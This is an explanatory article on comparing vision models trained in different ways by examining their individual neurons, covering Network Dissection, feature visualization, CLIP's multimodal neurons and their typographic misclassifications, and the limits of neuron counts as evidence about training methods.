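# Comparing Vision Models by Their Individual Neurons

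## What does it mean to compare vision models by their neurons?

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, which other software can use to work out what the image shows or where its objects are. Engineers train these networks on photographs that people have labelled, on photographs alone, or on photographs with their captions. They mostly rank these training methods by accuracy on a benchmark, usually ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some researchers also examine the individual neurons in the trained networks. They find out which images each neuron responds to, give it a description such as "dog fur" or "car wheel", and compare the results between networks trained in different ways.

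*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored the neurons of several networks against a long list of human-named concepts. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes this as probably the first framework for comparing how interpretable different models are. More recently, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels, with a supervised network of the same design that learned to sort images into 1,000 classes. It counts the single dimensions in each network whose sign separates one category of images from the rest with a score above 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DINOv2 has 26 such dimensions for cats and 6 for insects, while the supervised network has 48 and 36. Neither has any for food. The paper concludes that training on classification sharpens single dimensions but does not create the underlying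 organization.

That conclusion is about a way of training, and it takes several steps to reach it from evidence about single numbers inside two particular networks.

### Layers, neurons and activation maps

A network processes an image in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A convolutional layer slides filters, which are small blocks of weights, across its input. At each location, it multiplies a filter's weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Each filter therefore produces a grid with one number per location. This grid is called an activation map, and the filter's output as a whole is called a channel.

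The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 256 channels and produces one activation map per channel for any image. Each channel is one neuron (many papers say "unit"), and its activation is its value at a given location in the map. Researchers who want one number for the whole image can use the maximum or average of the map. If one of the neurons responds to wheels, a photograph of a bicycle gives a map with two high patches and low values elsewhere, while a photograph of a lake gives a map that is low everywhere. Together, the 256 maps are the layer's representation of the image.

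The patches from high layers are less precise than they look. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, noted that a single position in a high layer of such a network depends on a 195 by 195 pixel square of the 227 by 227 pixel input.

Researchers use the word "neuron" in slightly different ways. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) use "neuron" for a channel at one position and "channel" for the whole map. Comparisons of training methods mostly use whole channels, since each channel applies the same filter everywhere in the image.

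Most current vision models are vision transformers, which have no such filters sliding over their hidden layers. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. The network cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one extra vector, the class token, to gather information from the whole image. The vectors then pass through blocks made of attention layers, in which the patches exchange information, and feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately. A neuron is one entry in the vector, such as the seventeenth. An image 224 pixels wide gives 196 patches, so the neuron's values, arranged by patch position, form a 14 by 14 grid, which is the transformer's counterpart of an activation map.

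A claim about a transformer's neurons means little unless the paper says which vector they belong to. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with a transformer that represents each patch by 768 numbers almost everywhere, but by 3,072 in the middle of each feed-forward layer. When they tried to picture what single entries inside the attention layers respond to, they got noise. They got recognizable pictures from the 3,072 entries, read just after the nonlinear function (GELU). They suspect that the network uses 768 numbers to represent too many things.

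Ghiasi and colleagues also found that the maps stay local, even though every patch can draw on every other from the first layer on. One neuron in the fifth layer responded most to a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, and its map was high on the gravel and low on the lizard. The maps became roughly uniform only in the last layer.

### The families of training

In supervised training, a network learns from examples that people have labeled. *Self-supervised Visual Feature Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Jing and Tian, 2019) describes ImageNet as a set of about 1.3 million images, each labeled by a human worker with one of 1,000 classes. The network predicts a label for each image, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct label more probable.

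Self-supervised training needs no human labellers because it takes both the question and the answer from the image itself. The early methods that Jing and Tian survey trained networks on invented tasks, such as restoring the colours of a greyscale picture, putting shuffled pieces of an image back in order, or filling in a missing region. Researchers used these tasks, which have little practical use in themselves, because they hoped a network would have to learn something about what objects look like to solve them.

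Later methods train a network to produce similar outputs for different views of the same image. SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), creates these views by taking two random crops of each image in a batch and distorting their colours. It also trains the network to produce dissimilar outputs for views of different images. The colour distortion matters a great deal because crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution. Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms alone suffice to tell images apart, so without the distortion a network could match crops without using any information about objects. Such details are one reason to expect the training task to affect the neurons a network learns.

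DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, does not push the outputs for different images apart. It uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. The student receives large and small crops of an image, while the teacher receives only large ones, and training moves the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights, so the network in effect learns from a smoothed version of itself, which is why Caron and colleagues call the method self-distillation. To keep the two copies from settling on the same output for every image, DINO subtracts a running average of the teacher's output from that output and makes the result more peaked. DINOv2 and DINOv3 scaled the approach up. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters, using a pool of 1,689 million web images as its main data.

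Masked reconstruction is closer to the old invented tasks. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder (MAE). Its main network receives an image with about 75% of the patches missing, and a small add-on network has to reconstruct the missing pixels from the main network's output.

Language-supervised training uses images paired with captions. CLIP, the best-known example, learned from 400 million image-text pairs, according to *EA-Swin* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated video. One network encodes the image and another encodes the text, and training moves the encodings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. SigLIP changes the loss function to treat each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two match. Siméoni and colleagues call this family "weakly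 supervised" because people wrote the captions, but not as labels.

These families overlap. DINOv3 combines self-distillation with a loss on masked patches, and *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) classifies it as masked image modelling but the original DINO as contrastive learning. The paper's table of models also lists a different dataset for nearly every family, so anyone who compares the downloaded models is also comparing datasets. It lists ImageNet-21K for the supervised transformer, ImageNet-1K for MAE and DINO, and two billion captioned web images for an open copy of CLIP.

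### How a linear probe scores them

A network trained only to fill in missing patches does not output class names, so comparing it with other networks requires a test that works for all the families. The standard one is the linear probe. The experimenter freezes the network, runs labelled images through it and records the representation, usually from the last layer. The experimenter then trains a linear classifier on these recorded numbers. For each class, the classifier multiplies every number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the class with the highest total. The score is its accuracy on new images. A linear classifier is too simple to contribute much itself, so a high score means that the classes are already well separated in the representation. Chen and colleagues call the accuracy a proxy for the quality of the representation, and one should not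 claim much more for it.

By this measure, the gap between the families has narrowed. In 2021, Caron and colleagues reported 77.0% on ImageNet for a small transformer trained with DINO and 79.8% for the same architecture trained with supervision. In the comparison by Siméoni and colleagues, DINOv3 reaches 88.4%, SigLIP 2 reaches 89.1%, and the Perception Encoder, another language-supervised model, reaches 89.3%. They also list 89.5% for a supervised transformer with 22 billion parameters, but that figure is not strictly comparable because it comes from a slightly different protocol.

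A probe weighs all the neurons together. Its score carries no information about any one of them.

### Two ways of looking at a neuron

The more direct way is to search a dataset for the neuron's top-activating images, the ones on which its activation is highest. Girshick and colleagues ran about 10 million image regions through their network, sorted them by the activation of a single neuron, removed regions that overlapped with a higher-ranking one, and displayed the highest-ranked ones that remained. The top regions showed people for some neurons, and text, arrays of dots or shiny reflections for others. They did not average the regions, because an average would have hidden cases where a neuron responds to more than one kind of thing. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that vision papers commonly show only the top image, and finds that people understand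 it better when they also see which patch of the image produced the response.

Top-activating images are real photographs, and real photographs contain many things at once. If the lizard had appeared in all of the top images, nothing in the images alone would separate "gravel" from "lizard". Feature visualization tries to get around this by constructing an image from scratch:

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

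Here x is an image, a(x) is the neuron's activation on it (summed over all locations if the target is a whole channel), and x* is the image that maximizes the bracketed expression. The procedure starts from random noise. At each step, it computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the expression, then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it. Olah and colleagues typically took 2,560 steps.

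R(x) is the regularizer, a penalty on images that look unnatural. Without it, the method produces fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the neuron but would never appear in a photograph. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It penalizes speckle much more than smooth areas, but it also penalizes genuine edges. Olah and colleagues describe two other approaches. One shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up (strictly, this alters a(x) more than it adds a penalty). The other uses a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the second model. Every choice of R affects the images, so a side-by-side comparison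 of two networks needs at least the same R for both.

Researchers often use the two methods together, with good reason. Olah and colleagues show a neuron whose constructed image has eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. When they constructed several different images for the neuron, some had no eyes, and fur seemed the better description. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Researchers disagree about whether constructed images deserve this much trust in general.

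Another neuron in the same article is polysemantic, which means it responds to several different things, in this case cats, foxes and car bodies. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading the features over shared neurons. A feature here is a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Researchers train small networks called sparse autoencoders to find these directions.

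### From a picture to a claim about training

Whatever the method, a comparison of training methods by their neurons rests on the same chain of inference:

1. These images excite the neuron.
2. So the neuron detects concept C.
3. So the network uses C.
4. So the training method teaches C.

Ghiasi and colleagues, for example, found a neuron in a CLIP-trained transformer whose constructed image and top-activating photographs all had to do with death. They interpreted it as responding to the abstract concept of morbidity. They generalized from a handful of pictures of this and similar neurons to a family of training methods, concluding that language supervision produces neurons for complex abstract concepts, whereas models trained on images alone have simpler ones for physical objects and shapes.

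Researchers can make the steps more exact. For the second, they can call a neuron a concept detector if the match between its responses and a human-named concept exceeds a set threshold, or they can measure its selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one category than to others. The third step concerns the rest of the network, because a neuron can respond to wheels without anything downstream depending on it. For example, OpenAI's *Microscope*, a public catalogue of neuron visualizations, includes the claim that a certain car detector is built from a wheel detector and a window detector. To test whether a neuron matters to the output, an experimenter can ablate it, which means setting its activation to zero and seeing what changes. The fourth step needs networks that differ in their training and in as little else as possible.

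Any of the four steps can fail even when the others succeed. An error that affects both networks equally may cancel out in a comparison, which is an advantage over claims about a single network. But an error that affects one training method more than the other will look exactly like a real difference between the methods.

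## What can neurons show that a benchmark score cannot?

An ImageNet score measures how often a network picks the right label for photographs in one collection, but not which features the network relies on. One network might recognize animals by their outlines and another by their fur, and the two can score the same until someone tests them on images that combine one animal's outline with another's fur.

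Even changing the test images can reorder the training methods. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ResNet-50s, a common type of convolutional network, each trained on ImageNet by a different self-supervised method. They fitted a linear classifier to each network. On the usual test photographs, DINO came first with 75.1% accuracy and MoCo, a contrastive method, came third with 74.4%. The top three kept their order on new photographs that other researchers had collected in the same way. On a set of sketches, however, MoCo came first with 26.1% and DINO came eighth with 19.2%.

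How well an ImageNet score predicts performance also depends on the task. *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Marks and Cheng, 2024) tested 22 self-supervised networks on eight tasks that do not involve naming objects, such as estimating depth from a single photograph. Networks with higher ImageNet scores generally did better, but ImageNet accuracy accounted for 70% of the variation between networks in separating objects from their background and much less in estimating which way the surfaces in a room face. Among recent contrastive methods, those with better ImageNet scores were worse at estimating depth and surface direction.

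MAE and MaskFeat are the most instructive pair in that study. Both are transformers of the same size, trained on ImageNet by masked reconstruction, but MAE predicts the pixels of each missing patch, while MaskFeat predicts a summary of its edge directions. On indoor scenes, MaskFeat's depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth for 80% of pixels, compared with 66% for MAE. The paper attributes MaskFeat's strength to its prediction target, which the label "self-supervised" does not specify.

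### Different training, similar mistakes

Researchers can also look at which mistakes a network makes. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared eight self-supervised networks, all of them contrastive, with 24 supervised ones and with human volunteers. They measured whether two of these observers fail on the same images, using a number called error consistency:

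κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree by chance, given each one's accuracy. If two networks are each right 75% of the time, they would agree on 62.5% of images by chance (0.75² + 0.25²). If they actually agree on 85%, κ is 0.6. A κ of zero means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance.

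Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.32. Networks agreed much less with people but closely with each other, and a self-supervised network shared its mistakes with supervised networks as much as with other self-supervised ones. Geirhos and colleagues also showed the networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Most of the self-supervised networks classified these images by texture, as supervised networks do. SimCLR relied on texture less, in 58–61% of its decisions, but so did Inception-V3, a supervised network, at 60.7%.

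SimCLR was also much more robust than the others to some kinds of image distortion. Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether this came from its training objective or from the distorted images it was trained on. Each self-supervised network needed a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels, and this shared final step may have made the two groups look more alike than they are. The comparison predates DINO and MAE.

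Researchers now disagree about what the networks have in common. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that an image with conflicting cues forces a choice between them. They instead removed shape, texture or colour and measured how much performance fell. By this test, convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and modern training or newer architectures reduce that reliance considerably. The networks' mistakes overlap whoever is right about texture, but the dispute shows that evidence from behaviour needs interpreting, as evidence from neurons does.

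None of these studies needed to examine a neuron, but behavioural tests only find what somebody has thought to test. Someone has to suspect that texture matters before building a set of images of cats with elephant skin. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language, traced networks' outputs back to parts of the input. It found that models trained without labels are often right for the wrong reasons, relying on irrelevant features such as artifacts in the images. Looking inside a network can give researchers reason to suspect such a problem before anyone has a benchmark for it.

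### The multimodal neurons in CLIP

The best example is OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). The team examined the image half of several CLIP models, focusing on RN50x4, an enlarged ResNet-50, and mostly on the last convolutional layer. For each neuron, they looked at feature visualizations, the images that activated it most and, less usually, the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures of text. They classified a sample of 50 neurons by hand and judged 76% of them interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere between 64% and 88%.

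The team then checked a few neurons more thoroughly. They collected images across each neuron's whole range of activation, and a person sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. More than 90% of the images that drove one neuron above 30 standard deviations had to do with Donald Trump. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to his associates, such as Mike Pence. A neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names. Its medium activations are far more common and seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity, which a label based only on the top images would have missed.

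The best-known neuron in the study is number 244, the "Spider-Man" neuron. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to a picture of the word "spider". OpenAI compared it to neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Goh and colleagues compared it with a neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or text.

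That contrast is suggestive, but it involves only two hand-picked neurons, and one detects a particular character while the other detects faces in general. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models may contain multimodal neurons that nobody has found.

### From "$$$" to a piggy bank

Neuron 1330 responds to finance, including piggy banks and the string "$$$". If activity in this neuron counts as evidence for a piggy bank, writing "$$$" across a photograph of a dog should make the classifier more likely to answer "piggy bank". Goh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They printed a short text at the same eight places on each photograph, covering about 7% of the pixels, and counted how often the answer changed to the target class.

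The text "$$$" made the model misclassify 36.4% of the images as piggy banks, "meow" made it misclassify 46.5% as Siamese cats, and "trash" made it misclassify 95.4% as waste containers. The team found all three texts by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular writing. A handwritten label on a real object can also be enough to fool the model.

Studying the neurons gave the team specific, non-obvious texts to test, but the idea for the attacks did not come from the neurons alone. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the team discovered that it used text to classify images. The team also found effective texts without looking at neurons, by trying short ImageNet class names. One of these, "shark", succeeded 62.2% of the time, more often than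 "$$$". But a search through class names would never have tried "$$$" or "meow", because neither is a class name.

The experiment confirmed a prediction about the whole network, but it did not isolate the effect of neuron 1330, because text printed over a picture changes the activations of many neurons at once. *Dyslexify* (2026) later traced part of CLIP's sensitivity to written text to a set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the image. Switching these heads off improved accuracy on text-covered images by up to 22.06% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%.

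### Associations that no benchmark covered

OpenAI reported some disturbing neurons, including a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. ImageNet accuracy could not have revealed the first two, because ImageNet has no classes for terrorism or immigration.

A single neuron can respond to two things by accident, so Goh and colleagues checked one association across the whole layer. They showed the network pictures of words, recorded the layer's activations for each word, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words to remove the response common to all black text on a white background. The result for "Terrorist" had a similarity of 0.52 to the result for "Muslims" (1 would mean that the two point in the same direction). No other word scored higher, apart from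 words containing "terror". This is much better evidence than the neuron alone, but it still doesn't show what the model does with the representation. Goh and colleagues treat neurons for sensitive topics as warning signs, but note that they don't have to lead to prejudiced output. A neuron that responds to hate speech, for example, might help match hateful images to captions that refute them.

### No San Francisco neuron

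The study also gives a good reason not to conclude too much from a missing neuron. OpenAI staff ran their own photographs through CLIP and noticed that it could often recognize San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. This is an anecdote, but it fits earlier tests in which CLIP identified very precisely where photographs were taken. The team looked hard for a "San Francisco" neuron but did not find one, and they could not break the city down into a few neurons with obvious meanings, such as "California" plus "city". They believe the model does contain the information, as a direction in activation space or in some more complex form.

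A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a photograph of San Francisco raises the activation of each of 400 neurons by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, and that the neurons otherwise vary independently. If we compare one photograph of the city with one of somewhere else, any single neuron will be higher for the San Francisco photograph only about 53% of the time, so nobody looking at its top-activating images would think of the city. The sum of the 400 activations will be higher about 92% of the time, because the small shifts add up while the random variation largely cancels out. A linear probe could easily use that sum.

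CLIP has clearer examples of this. Most of the people it recognizes have no neuron of their own. It also distinguishes more emotions than it has emotion neurons, by combining those neurons. For example, "bored" is roughly a "relaxed" neuron plus a "grumpy" one. For this and similar combinations, the team artificially raised the activation of the most important neuron in each while the network processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up.

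The absence of a neuron for a concept is no evidence that the network lacks information about it. *The Signs Were Always There* found no food dimension in either of its networks, for example, but this does not mean that either is bad at recognizing food. Bau and colleagues found no colour detectors even in a network trained to colour greyscale photographs. A count of neurons measures how much of a network's information lines up with single neurons. If one training method spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons and another concentrates it in three, the second will produce a higher count even if a probe reads the concept equally well from both networks.

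Counts are unstable for other reasons too. Every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined has a neuron for Australia, but some have none for the United Kingdom, which seems to be absorbed into a Europe neuron. Donald Trump is the only person for whom they found a neuron in every model. The models differ in size, so they are not repeated runs of the same training, but Goh and colleagues describe the choice of regions and people as seemingly random in part. The count also depends on how a region neuron is defined. In RN50x4, the share of neurons that respond to geographic regions is 2.5% by a strict rule, about 4% by a relatively conservative estimate, and perhaps 8% by a liberal one. A difference of that size between two training methods could come entirely from how the neurons were counted.

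### Hypotheses, explanations and rankings

Researchers use neurons to form hypotheses about what a network will do, to explain known differences in behaviour, and to rank training methods. These uses need different amounts of evidence.

Raising hypotheses requires the least accuracy from neuron labels. An incomplete or even wrong label can still suggest an experiment worth running, and the result of that experiment doesn't depend on the label being right. The CLIP study strongly supports this use. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2025) went further, using neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as ships and cars, to mass-produce images that CLIP misclassifies.

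The CLIP study is weaker as an explanation. CLIP was already known to do unusually well on sketches and cartoons, and OpenAI suggests that its multimodal neurons are a simple reason. If the same neuron responds to a photograph and a drawing of a spider, a classifier that relies on it should handle both. The team also found similar features in an experimental version of CLIP that learned by predicting the words of captions, which suggests that the captions matter more than the training method. But CLIP may also do well on drawings simply because its training images included many of them. OpenAI's explanation would be better supported if ablating the multimodal neurons reduced accuracy more on sketches than on photographs, and more than ablating other neurons did. The same experiment could be tried on MoCo's advantage over DINO on sketches.

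Ranking training methods by their neurons requires the most evidence, and the CLIP study does not provide enough. The networks must differ in little besides their training, and their neurons must be labelled by the same rules. A ranking also needs several training runs per method and some way to count information that no single neuron carries. Goh and colleagues set out to describe CLIP, and their 76% figure covers one layer of one network, with no comparable figure for a supervised or self-supervised network.

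## What did the first systematic count of concept detectors find?

Judging neurons by hand, as the CLIP team did, is slow, and another team might judge differently. Bau and colleagues had already published an alternative in 2017, Network Dissection, which labels and scores every neuron in a convolutional network by a fixed rule. Anyone can apply the same rule to another network and compare the counts. Bau and colleagues compared 10 self-supervised networks and a range of supervised ones this way. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues raised the number of self-supervised networks to 12 and added further checks.

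### A dictionary of labelled pixels

The rule needs images in which the location of each concept is already known. The team merged five existing collections into one, called Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"). According to Bau and colleagues, it has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts comprise 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (These add up to more than 1,197, apparently because a word like "skyscraper" can name both an object and a scene.)

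Most labels apply to particular pixels, but a texture or scene label covers the whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The team merged synonyms and kept only concepts with at least ten images. Coverage is still uneven, with an average of 38 images per scene and 854 per part.

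### How a neuron gets its label

The experimenter runs all of Broden through the network and records the neuron's activation a at every location of every activation map. The neuron's threshold T is the value that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of these locations:

P(a > T) = 0.005

Each neuron has its own threshold, so it doesn't matter if one neuron's activations run into the hundreds while another's never pass 2.

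An activation map is much coarser than the image, so the experimenter enlarges it to the size of the labelled image, filling in the new points with weighted averages of their neighbours. The pixels at which the enlarged map reaches T form the neuron's mask, M(x), for image x. The experimenter then compares this mask with L(x), the pixels that have the label for a given concept:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

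IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept divided by the number in at least one of them. Both counts are totals over the whole dataset, so each pair of neuron and concept gets a single score. They exclude images that have no labels of the relevant category. Otherwise a texture detector would get a lower score for responding to stripes in a photograph whose textures nobody had labelled.

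The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector. The layer's score is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, which the team calls the number of unique detectors.

Two lists from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where the team worked, show why it helps to count concepts as well as neurons. Both describe an AlexNet trained on scene labels. *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes the network early in training, and *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes it much later. The number of detectors grew by only 14, but the number of concepts more than doubled.

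### What a score of 0.04 means

If a neuron's mask covers 1,000 pixels across the whole dataset, the concept "car" covers 5,000, and the two share 300, their union is 1,000 + 5,000 − 300 = 5,700 pixels. The IoU is therefore 300/5,700 = 0.053. The neuron counts as a car detector, although 70% of its mask is outside the car pixels and it misses 94% of them.

This threshold is low, but a mask placed at random would not be expected to reach it. If the 1,000 pixels are the top 0.5% of 200,000, cars cover 2.5% of the total, and a random mask would include about 25 car pixels and score 0.004. The neuron in the example includes twelve times as many. Its activity is clearly related to cars, but most people would expect more from a "car detector".

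The score also cannot get close to 1. Even if the neuron responded only to cars, its IoU would be 1,000/5,000 = 0.2, because its mask is much smaller than the area that cars cover. For a concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels, the maximum IoU is below 0.04 (0.5% divided by 12.5%), so no neuron could qualify as its detector. This could easily affect common colours, since Broden has only eleven colour names for all its pixels.

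Many real detectors score higher than the one in the example. Bau and colleagues show a car neuron with a score of 0.13 and a road neuron with 0.15, both from an AlexNet trained on scenes. Some bus and airplane detectors in deeper networks score above 0.25.

Network Dissection reports that the exact cut-off of 0.04 doesn't matter for comparisons, because a different value changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks the same.

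The counts change with the cut-off. MIT CSAIL's *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the label and score of every neuron in one layer of a network that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video frame. Counting only neurons listed at 0.05 or more leaves 39 neurons and 17 concepts. Including every neuron listed at 0.04 gives 66 neurons and 24 concepts, more than in the title, because the list rounds scores to two decimal places and some of these neurons are actually just below the cut-off. A total such as "21 concepts" therefore means little by itself. If networks kept the same order at different cut-offs, their ranking would be more trustworthy, but this would not reveal a bias that favours the same networks at every cut-off.

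The choice of 0.5% for the mask also affects which label a neuron gets. Zhou and colleagues describe one neuron sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses. With a larger mask, the best match for both is "brown". The team chose a small mask to bring out the more specific responses.

### Supervised and self-supervised networks

Among the supervised networks, deeper architectures had more unique detectors. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on Places, a collection of photographs sorted into scenes such as kitchens and coasts, had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. The Places networks had neurons for cars and lamps even though they were never given labels for either. The team's explanation is that scenes are made up of objects, so detecting objects helps a network recognize scenes.

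Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give the number of object detectors in four of these networks. The table's last row is a count from MIT CSAIL's list for the sound network.

| Network | Trained on | Neurons in the layer | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places labels | 256 | 81 | 40 |
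| ResNet | ImageNet labels | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places labels | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |
| AlexNet | Sound | 256 | 7 | 5 |

The 12 self-supervised methods date from 2015 to 2017. Some trained a network on invented tasks using photographs, such as solving jigsaw puzzles or colorization. Others used video and trained a network to put frames in order or track moving patches. One network used VGG, and the rest used AlexNet or an architecture derived from it.

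These networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The AlexNet trained on Places365, a version of Places with 365 scene categories, had the largest number of unique detectors in this comparison. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues say that no self-supervised task came close to supervision by ImageNet or Places.

In the sound network, 37 of the 48 detectors are for textures, and nine of those are labeled "banded". The rest include detectors for cars, heads and hair. Zhou and colleagues point out that recognizing cars and people could help a network predict sounds, though no neuron qualified as a detector for "person" itself (the best score was 0.03). Two networks that learned from camera movement have detectors for even fewer concepts, and many of these detectors also share a label. MIT CSAIL's *60/256 units covering 16 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* includes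 at least ten neurons for "lined", and MIT CSAIL's *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* includes nine for "veined".

The team suggested that neurons come to represent the concepts a network needs for its training task. Their evidence includes the colorization network, which had almost no colour detectors. But this network receives greyscale images, so its neurons could only respond to a colour by inferring it from shapes and textures. The task requires such inferences, so if neurons represent whatever the task needs, one might have expected more colour detectors. The result better supports a weaker claim, that neurons are unlikely to detect something missing from the network's input.

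Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on COCO, a dataset with five captions per photograph, together with a second network that wrote the captions. Many object detectors emerged, which the team took as a sign that captions contain high-level information about images. That is plausible, but this network was a ResNet, whereas nearly all the self-supervised networks were AlexNets, and architecture has a large effect on the count. A ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs without captions would have been a much better comparison.

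### What else changes the count

In the most useful experiments of the 2017 work, the team changed one thing at a time about a single network, an AlexNet trained to classify scenes.

They first retrained it three times from different random starting weights. All three networks reached an accuracy of about 50.0% and had similar numbers of detectors, so the count was not an accident of one training run. They did not repeat this check for the self-supervised networks.

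Next they removed dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Accuracy fell slightly, to 49.2%, and the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. The self-supervised networks differ from the supervised ones in the same way, but here the labels stayed the same.

Batch normalization had a larger effect. This technique rescales each neuron's activations to a common average and spread within each batch of images. It cut the number of detectors significantly, although accuracy was 50.5%, slightly above the original. The team's guess is that it makes it easier for a network to spread concepts over mixtures of neurons. (A random rotation of the layer, which mixes the neurons without losing information, also lowers the count.)

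Layer size also affects the number of detectors. When the team tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons and simplified the layers after it, many more unique detectors emerged, while accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added few concepts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may favour large networks. Dividing by the number of neurons would tend to favour small ones. In the table above, the ResNet trained on ImageNet detects 75 different objects and the AlexNet only 21, but the ResNet detects one object per 27 neurons and the AlexNet one per 12. VGG, rather than ResNet, ranked highest among the architectures on this kind of ratio.

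Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. Some neurons changed labels during training, including two that responded to roads before they became detectors for cars and airplanes.

The team also took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places. Of its 256 neurons, 139 kept their labels. One that had responded to white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog neurons became detectors for horses and cows. Of the 117 neurons that changed, 47 kept responding to a similar shape and 31 to a similar texture. This is good evidence that the training data influence what neurons detect, because the team compared the same neurons before and after the change of dataset.

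These results make the comparison of 12 self-supervised networks hard to interpret. Other research groups designed the networks, which were all based on AlexNet but may have differed in normalization or dropout. The networks also learned from different images, some from photographs and others from video. Among supervised AlexNets, changing only the dataset raised the number of detected objects from 21 to 40. A gap between a supervised and a self-supervised network could come from any of these differences, as well as from the use of human labels.

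### Do people agree with the labels?

The team checked the automatic labels against human judgement, using an AlexNet trained on scenes. In earlier work, people had written short descriptions of its neurons, and other raters had confirmed the descriptions for 194 of the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer. In the new check, raters saw a word or phrase for each neuron, along with 15 images in which the most active patches were highlighted. They judged whether the phrase described most of the patches, without knowing whether a person or the program had supplied it. They accepted 91% of the human-written descriptions and 71% of the automatic labels.

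The automatic labels did worse in earlier layers, and raters accepted only 37% of the first layer's labels. Some of the disagreements are easy to understand. In the fourth layer, the program labelled one neuron "crosswalk" when people had described it as "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" when people had described it as "windows".

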